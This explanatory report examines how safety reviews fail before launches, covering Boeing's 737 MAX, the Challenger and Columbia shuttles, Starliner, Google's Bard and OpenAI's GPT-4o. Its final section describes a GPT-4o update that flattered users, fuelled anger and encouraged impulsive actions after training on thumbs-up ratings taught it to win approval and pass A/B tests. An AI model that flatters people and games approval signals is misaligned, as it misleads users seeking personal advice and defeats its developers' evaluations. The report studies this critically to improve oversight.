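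The trial did not settle the matter. On 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might have left questions about the launches unresolved, because his claims concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-making company.

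By Murati's account, the review went ahead because a senior executive doubted her chief executive's word and could ask the company's top lawyer. A junior product manager might have hesitated to do either. In that case, the model would have launched without any recorded disagreement, because the safety board's members would not have known about it.

### How Boeing's software outgrew its review

The case of Boeing's 737 MAX is much better documented. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from sources including Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the resulting report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification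 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), but the government's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities agreed with much of it.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading.

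Early on, Boeing had tried to limit the review of MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees, worried that presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing wanted, among other things, to spare pilots of the older 737 any simulator training before they flew the MAX. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, accepted the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had chosen to keep the MCAS name. The committee concedes that the description was technically accurate, and that Boeing sometimes told the FAA that the function was new. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the FAA did not review MCAS in detail at this stage because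 Boeing had indicated that it would seldom activate.

As first designed, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The events in the table come mainly from the House report. The right-hand column shows what should have happened under a rule that tied each approval to a particular design.

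| Date | What happened | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 a.m. | The MAX programme's leaders approve the stronger MCAS | Boeing withdraws the old safety assessment and sends the FAA's engineers a new one, with updated certification plans |
| 30 March 2016, 11:16 a.m. | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An official who does not know of the redesign agrees | The request identifies the current design, and the official waits for the new assessment |
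| June 2016 | A test pilot finds MCAS countering his attempts to adjust the aircraft. Engineers discuss a faulty sensor and decide against a redesign | Boeing tests repeated activation at the new strength and puts the results in the formal certification record |
| Summer 2016 | FAA test pilots fly with the stronger MCAS | They alert the FAA's certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training |
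| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits versions of two safety analyses that bear on MCAS. The FAA hands it the final approval of both | The FAA keeps the approval until its own engineers have compared the analyses with the current design |

Boeing should have reopened the review as soon as the design changed. It had assessed the safety of software that moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and could not conclude from this that pilots would cope when the software moved it four times as far. Two activations could now move the stabiliser by up to 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 under the old design. After the Indonesian crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations without any response from the pilot made the control column too heavy to move. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told the committee that Boeing would have to update the certification plans to inform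 the FAA of such a change. The panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated them to cover the software's new low-speed role, and that the preliminary safety assessment was also out of date.

The request about the manual came little more than three hours after the leadership meeting. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who sent it knew of the redesign. If he didn't, both he and the FAA official may have acted in good faith on a description that had gone out of date that morning. A rule that required him to identify the design in his request would have forced him to find out whether it had changed.

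In June an engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor was faulty. Another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. At a meeting a week later, staff concluded that the problem needed no redesign and that the small changes they had agreed on needed no further flight testing. Boeing recorded its reasons for dismissing the danger of repeated activation in an email summary but left them out of the formal certification documents, so later reviewers could not easily learn that anyone had raised the question.

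In 2015 the FAA delegated several parts of the stabiliser review to Boeing but kept the safety analysis that covered MCAS for itself, which gave it a last opportunity to review the system. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's submission but delegated the approval to Boeing too. A month later it marked another analysis "rejected" because some information needed correcting, and in the same step let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

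### Who knew about the stronger MCAS

FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had changed and could now operate at low speeds, but the certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the expanded version at work during certification flights. According to The Columbian, Boeing did mention the change in briefings but played down its importance. The FAA conceded that communication had failed both with Boeing and inside the agency, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

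Knowledge was just as uneven inside Boeing, where many engineers with no power to approve MCAS understood it better than Teal, who had formal authority over it. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed a reaction within four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018, the company issued six internal documents that mentioned the slow reaction. At least four authorised representatives worked on these documents or received copies, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and no specific requirement obliged Boeing to do so. When Teal approved MCAS, he didn't know about the slow reaction, or that the system relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

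Much of this fits the definition of a coordination failure, since an FAA engineer who knew what the test pilots knew would probably have demanded a fuller review. But the 2013 plan was a deliberate attempt to attract less scrutiny. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing meant to deceive or merely showed poor judgement when it kept information about MCAS from pilots.

The regulator's procedures also allowed much of what happened. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The inspector general also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and recommended updating the Changed Product Rule, which governs the certification of altered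 designs. That recommendation was still open in June 2026, more than five years later.

### What a rule on scope must specify

A company should define launches by who gains access and what the system can newly do, so that staff can't keep a launch out of review by how they classify it. Labels such as "research preview" and "addition to Speed Trim" can be accurate and still give reviewers no reason to look. Every launch that meets the definition should go to review unless someone exempts it in writing. The exemption should include its author, the reason and the exact version it covers. Reviewers should receive it before the launch and be able to reject it. Murati could then have asked to see the exemption and, finding none, known that the launch had to go to review.

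The person who writes an exemption should not also be responsible for the launch date. Boeing's authorised representative had a duty to the FAA and the public but was also a Boeing employee. OpenAI's present framework handles this better because it leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could make the person in charge of each launch responsible for bringing those cases to the group.

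A contract needs to cover launches by a partner, because OpenAI's internal policy does not bind Microsoft's engineers. It should apply to any use by people outside the two companies, including small tests, and specify whose approval the partner needs and how soon the reviewers must answer. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can also withhold access until the reviewers have approved a particular use. A partner with its own copy can bypass that control, so the developer would have to rely on usage records and penalties. Both companies should have to report an unapproved launch to their boards, so that directors do not have to learn of it informally.

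To handle later changes, each approval should apply to a fixed version, list the assumptions behind it and set limits beyond which it lapses. For MCAS, the assumptions and limits would have included a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees, operation only at higher speeds and a pilot reaction within four seconds. For an AI model, they might include the model's version, the tools it can use, its filters and who has access. Engineers should compare every new version with the one reviewers last examined. If they compare it only with the version just before it, ten updates that each raise a model's score on a hacking test by 5% will look minor, although together they raise it by 63%. When an approval lapses, the company should tell everyone who relied on it, including the people who write the user instructions.

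Reviewers could apply such a broad rule by screening every change briefly and fully reviewing only some. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a year and a full review takes one person three weeks. Fully reviewing every change would take 1,200 weeks of work, enough to occupy about 26 people. Screening each change for half an hour would take only 200 hours, and if one in twenty went on to full review, those 20 reviews would add 60 weeks. Screening will miss some dangerous changes, as Boeing's engineers did in June 2016 when they judged the sensor problem too small to need a redesign. Numerical limits would help, because a screener could apply them without relying on the engineers' confidence. But no list of limits will anticipate every danger, so reviewers also need the power to order a full review of a change that falls within them.

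A rule on scope must also settle whether a system stays in use while reviewers reopen its approval. The FAA began its first detailed look at MCAS more than two months after the Indonesian crash. One FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might crash 15 more times if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the company expected to finish by July 2019, and a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

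## Why did NASA's launch process fail to stop flights its engineers feared?

NASA officials held every scheduled readiness meeting and signed every certificate before the space shuttle Challenger flew on 28 January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers two levels below the official in charge heard the advice, argued against it and treated the matter as settled once Thiokol's management changed its position. The official in charge did not learn of the objection before the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

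### Four levels of certificate

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a four-level Flight Readiness Review that began with the contractors.

| Level | Who | What they certified | Before Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | In writing, that the parts they supplied were ready to fly | Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol signed for the boosters on 9 January |
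| III | NASA project managers at the space centres | That they endorsed the contractor's certificate | Lawrence Mulloy, booster manager at the Marshall centre in Alabama, signed on 15 January |
| II | Shuttle programme manager at the Johnson centre in Texas | That every part had passed manufacture, assembly and testing | Arnold Aldrich held this post |
| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight, with the chief engineer, centre directors and contractors | That the whole shuttle was ready | Jesse Moore's review took place on 15 January |

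A Mission Management Team was then responsible from 48 hours before launch until the crew was safely out after landing. It met a day before each scheduled launch to close open items and discuss new problems. At its meeting on 25 January, nobody raised a technical issue.

Each booster was built from stacked segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against the hot gas inside. In December 1982 NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and it had no reliable backup. In July 1985, after inspectors found that a main seal had failed on an earlier flight, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger did not mention the O-rings.

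Aldrich told the Commission that he might have learned of the O-ring damage in three other ways. Projects had to log every flight anomaly and report it to his office, but the booster project did not class O-ring damage as an anomaly. Marshall's managers discussed the seals with NASA headquarters in the summer of 1985 without involving him. The money for new casings to test the joints also went directly from headquarters to Marshall, bypassing his office. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the problem, but the Commission found that he had not conveyed its seriousness to Level I.

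### The teleconference of 27 January

A question from a NASA manager prompted the objection. After high winds forced a day's delay, Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager at about 1 p.m. whether the company had any concerns about the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, Thiokol had calculated an O-ring temperature of 53°F, and hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, leaving black soot.

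Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold would delay the seal by a fraction of a second. At ignition, gas pressure pushes the first rubber ring into the gap it must seal, but it also bends the joint open, so the second ring gradually loses contact. The second ring could probably stop a leak during the first 0.17 seconds, but probably not after that. Cold makes the rubber stiffer, which Boisjoly compared to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiffer ring would take longer to seat, so the first ring might still be leaking when the second could no longer back it up.

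In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting to launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as advice to delay and wanted to alert Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed answers. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

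The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy replied that the data did not change the accepted reasons for flying. He objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he later explained that he meant Thiokol's reading of the data. On the call, he also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

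Thiokol therefore had an effective veto, but its managers gave it up. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not convincing the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that management had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. They argued that a ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

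Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that no one had polled him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, went on arguing for a delay after the call. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

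Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around half an hour later and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the launch chain, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. No safety specialist could object either, because nobody had invited one to the teleconference, and the Rogers Commission found that none sat on the Mission Management Team.

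### Who had to prove what

Thiokol's engineers did not have the data to show that the joint would fail. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and had been trying since October to get measurements of how rubber springs back when cold. Lund testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to launch, but this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." If a launch goes ahead unless someone proves it dangerous, missing evidence favours launching. OpenAI's 2026 rule for alarms during training puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

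The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said the same of himself. But another objection reached Aldrich that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, told him that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Aldrich consulted three senior NASA engineering managers, who all recommended going ahead, and he did. The Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous but found the decision to launch questionable, and it again saw NASA requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. A contractor's written limit of 53°F would have been much harder to set aside than Rockwell's hedged warning. Still, the officials gave their assurances after the crew had died, so these are weaker evidence than Aldrich's response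 to the ice warning.

### The flights missing from the comparison

The Commission's findings, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), suggest that temperature did make a difference. Of the 24 launches there had been, O-ring damage appeared on four of the 21 in air of 61°F or warmer and on all three in colder air. During the call, however, someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. This was true, and it seemed to show that temperature mattered little.

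| Air temperature at launch | Launches | With O-ring damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 61°F | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 61°F or above | 21 | 4 | 19% |

The link between cold and damage is visible only when the 17 undamaged flights are included, because all of them were warm. Someone who looked only at the seven damaged flights, three cold and four warm, could reasonably conclude that cold was not the cause. The Rogers Commission printed a graph of the damaged flights together with a graph of every flight.

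If temperature had no effect, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5) / (24 × 23 × 22), or about 1 in 58. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the dividing line at 61°F was chosen with knowledge of the results and three flights are a very small sample. The table also does not show how likely the joint was to fail on 28 January, when the air was at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. But the engineers could have used it to give a better answer to the remark about the 75°F flight. Both sides had access to the flight records, but neither made the full comparison that night.

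### Did the managers break the rules or follow them?

The Commission called the decision-making process seriously flawed. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain problems instead of reporting them, and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". It also blamed pressure from an overambitious flight schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. She explained the launch by two processes that don't require wrongdoing.

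Normalisation of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept something their own standards once treated as a fault. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of a ring, the worst damage of its kind ever found on a recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the next Level I review. As further flights came back with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission. By 1986 Thiokol was judging the rings' safety by measuring its margin against the worst damage so far.

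Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, is the way an organisation's divisions and reporting rules keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Summaries get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and they tend to lose doubts before conclusions. For example, once the booster project had decided that O-ring damage was normal, the reporting rules kept it out of Aldrich's anomaly log.

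Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy said the cold violated no launch criterion and required no waiver, so it was a Level III matter, like many others that never went to Aldrich. Aldrich said the rules required critical problems to go up to him and to Moore. Both accounts can be accurate, because the people who decided what was critical had already concluded that this matter was not. The failure to report the 1981 damage also came after only two shuttle flights, too early for a crowded flight schedule to explain it. Even Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying with damaged rings at temperatures within past experience.

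The Commission's account explains the night of the call better than Vaughan's does, including why Thiokol changed its answer in half an hour. A manager following routine would have held the launch when the contractor said no, and two people on the call testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Vaughan argues that Marshall's managers challenged everybody's data, and that Thiokol's sudden limit of 53°F was hard to reconcile with its earlier willingness to fly. That explains the hard questions, but not why Mason asked Lund to stop thinking as an engineer. Witnesses disagreed about the pressure from Marshall. Boisjoly felt it strongly, while Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, which he had an obvious interest in saying. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA was still flying the joint in 1986.

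Moore and Aldrich's decision to launch was probably a coordination failure, since they lacked information that would likely have changed it. Mulloy, Reinartz and Thiokol's managers had heard the objection, but nothing in their testimony suggests that they expected the joint to fail. They seem to have misjudged the risk, although they did so under pressure and then kept the objection from the people above them.

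### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster three months earlier, and managers had let the next shuttle fly without classifying that strike as an in-flight anomaly. Engineers saw the new strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. The obvious way to find out was to ask the military to photograph Columbia in orbit.

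In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for such pictures. Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. Four days later, Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked Lambert Austin, an engineering manager at Johnson. On the same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own engineering management to ask whether NASA could beg an outside agency for help.

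Hale and Austin each approached the Defense Department informally, and it began to act. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and tried to find out who had a requirement for the pictures. She asked several managers, but not Rocha's team. When none of them claimed the requirement, she ended the request. Rocha took this as a refusal. He wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

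The board traced much of this to the standing of Rocha's team. NASA's procedures provided for a formal investigating team with a clear reporting line to the mission's managers, but nobody had set this one up that way. The team sent its request for photographs up through the engineering department, while Ham was looking for a request from within the shuttle programme. The team also had to show that it needed the photographs, which was hard to do without knowing how bad the damage was. Safety staff attended the management meetings this time, but the board found them passive. In 1986 Reinartz had at least decided to keep the engineers' concerns at his level, but in 2003 nobody with authority ever ruled on whether the engineers needed the photographs, because none of the managers treated the question as theirs.

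Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight. The board, which Vaughan advised, concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

### How far NASA had changed by the time of Starliner

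After Columbia, NASA gave its engineers a line of authority independent of the managers running each programme. The first crewed flight of Starliner, a Boeing capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, tested how much NASA's habits had changed. It launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Five thrusters failed as the capsule neared the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer debating whether the two astronauts could safely return in the capsule.

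On 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, saying that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its safety requirements for human spaceflight (NASA, 2024). Disagreement among the experts now counted against flying, whereas in 1986 the engineers had lost the argument because they could not prove their case. Senior officials were unanimous, according to Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails*, and Bill Nelson, then NASA's head, said that the two lost shuttles had influenced the decision. PBS's *NASA decides 2 astronauts will stay in space until 2025* contrasted the open debate with the stifled dissent before both disasters. Tribou (2025), in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, reported that NASA's outside safety panel commended the agency's handling of the flight.

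NASA's investigators, who interviewed 66 people, gave a much less flattering account. NASA released their report on 19 February 2026 and classed Starliner's crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers the loss of a shuttle but also any accident costing more than $2 million. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that thrusters had already failed on Starliner's two uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, said the inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding the root cause, or had accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without settling whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. This closely resembles what Vaughan described, and people at NASA had read her work by then.

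The investigators also found that the programme was under pressure because NASA wanted a second company, besides SpaceX, that could fly its astronauts. Isaacman said in the NASA announcement that the agency had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. Because launch dates kept slipping by small amounts, the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch. A team that is usually preparing to fly has little time to reopen an old problem.

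The debate over the return was also worse than it had looked from outside. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Roulette reported that others described yelling in meetings, and that one told the investigators there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt obliged to attend every one in case the decision was made there.

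In its next annual report, the safety panel traced some of this confusion to the fact that NASA had not formally declared a mishap or close call while Starliner was in orbit. The panel found that this left staff unsure who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Panel members said in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that a declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Rocha's team had also lacked this kind of formal standing in 2003.

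Even so, NASA's leaders heard the doubts and acted on them. Their decision looks sound in hindsight. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for controlling one of the capsule's movements. If the remaining thruster had also failed, anyone on board would have died. NASA's wish for two providers had distorted the debate about Starliner, but having a second provider also made caution easier, because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home.

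Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight. NASA said the safety panel has asked it to require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls. Isaacman said he did not want to keep setting target dates that the programme could not meet, and ruled out another crew on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected the causes. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that the next flight, which will carry only cargo, still had no firm date in June 2026 and might be up to a year away.

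## What happens in AI companies when reviewers object or the date is already set?

AI companies have launched systems despite their reviewers' doubts without anyone breaking a rule. In the best-documented cases, the reviewers lacked the authority to block the launch, the time to find grounds for objecting, or quantitative evidence for their concerns.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to some users on 21 March 2023. This was six months before Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the case is a poor guide to Google's present rules. The evidence comes from two press investigations of April 2023, which both relied on current and former employees and on internal documents. Communications Today reprinted the New York Times' article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, and Insurance Journal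 reprinted Bloomberg's as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Google asked staff to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post. The Responsible Innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles, was responsible for the formal assessment. In March two of its reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

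Gennai told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose "a limited experimental launch" with more training, guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

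In her reply to the Times, she explained why a recommendation did not belong in the document, but she did not deny removing one. By her account, reviewers could list dangers but could not advise against the launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product labelled an "experiment", and the same label also limited what reviewers inside the company could write.

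It is unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they knew, they used their authority to overrule the advice. If they didn't, they had a longer list of risks without the reviewers' conclusion, which is a much weaker warning because any new product comes with a list of risks.

Google did review Bard, although two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of the company's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for its cloud business and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Some staff thought Google had checked Bard well enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

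### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first major use of OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation from that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

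OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. It recognised that the launch had been stressful and promised to allow more time in future. A representative of the testing team told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

The same representative said that in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. He said the testers also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

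The fallback was a good idea because it let the testers reject the new model without delaying the launch. But it only helped if a test result was clearly alarming. A puzzling result might have taken three weeks to understand, and the plan didn't allow time for that.

When the launch date is fixed, every earlier delay also shortens testing. If a launch is eight weeks away and training should take five, the testers have three weeks. If training overruns by two weeks, they have one, without anyone having to decide that testing matters less.

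Staff expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, states that under the rules of the time OpenAI could launch a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked from early March until late June, well past the launch. Some of the later work presumably concerned the features that OpenAI had held back.

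Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but some evaluators now had less than a week, and one called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). A former employee also objected that OpenAI ran tests on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that its engineers were still changing.

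OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient, The Decoder reported. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days is weak evidence by itself, since a computer can run in hours what once took a team weeks. But automation does less to speed up slow work such as trials with human experts, and a short schedule may leave those tests out. OpenAI's claim about checkpoints also needs somebody to compare the tested version with the one customers get. Boeing's engineers, too, thought their later changes to MCAS were too small to need more tests.

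### The update that users liked

Later that month OpenAI launched a faulty update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's review of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank for a company's account of its own launch decision. It admits that some of OpenAI's experts had noticed something wrong before the launch.

The fault was sycophancy: the updated model was too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them asked it for deeply personal advice.

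OpenAI traces the fault to training. Its engineers refine a basic model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

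The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing, known inside OpenAI as "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who spend time with it | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some disliked the new tone and style. Nobody named sycophancy |
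| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by a malicious user, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

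### Why the ratings outweighed the doubts

The developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks" (Willison (2025)). The choice is understandable, because an A/B result is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, meaning that a colleague can check the figures. A manager can't check a remark like "It felt slightly off" or tell from it how serious the problem is. A manager can also point to good figures if a launch goes wrong, but has little to justify a delay based on a tester's hunch if the hunch was mistaken.

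The favourable ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to enjoy sycophancy, at least at first, so a sycophantic model may do better in an A/B test than a sound one. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were among the things the A/B test measured. If that training had taught the model to win approval in the wrong way, this would have looked like a success in the test.

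Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed updates are sycophantic, and 80% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others do well in A/B tests. Then 620 updates pass, of which 80 are sycophantic, so a good result raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 13%. Suppose also that expert testers sense something wrong in half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the others. Among the updates that passed, they would have doubts about 94, of which 40, or about 43%, are sycophantic. An executive would therefore be wrong to dismiss the experts' doubts because of good ratings, which in this example make sycophancy slightly more likely.

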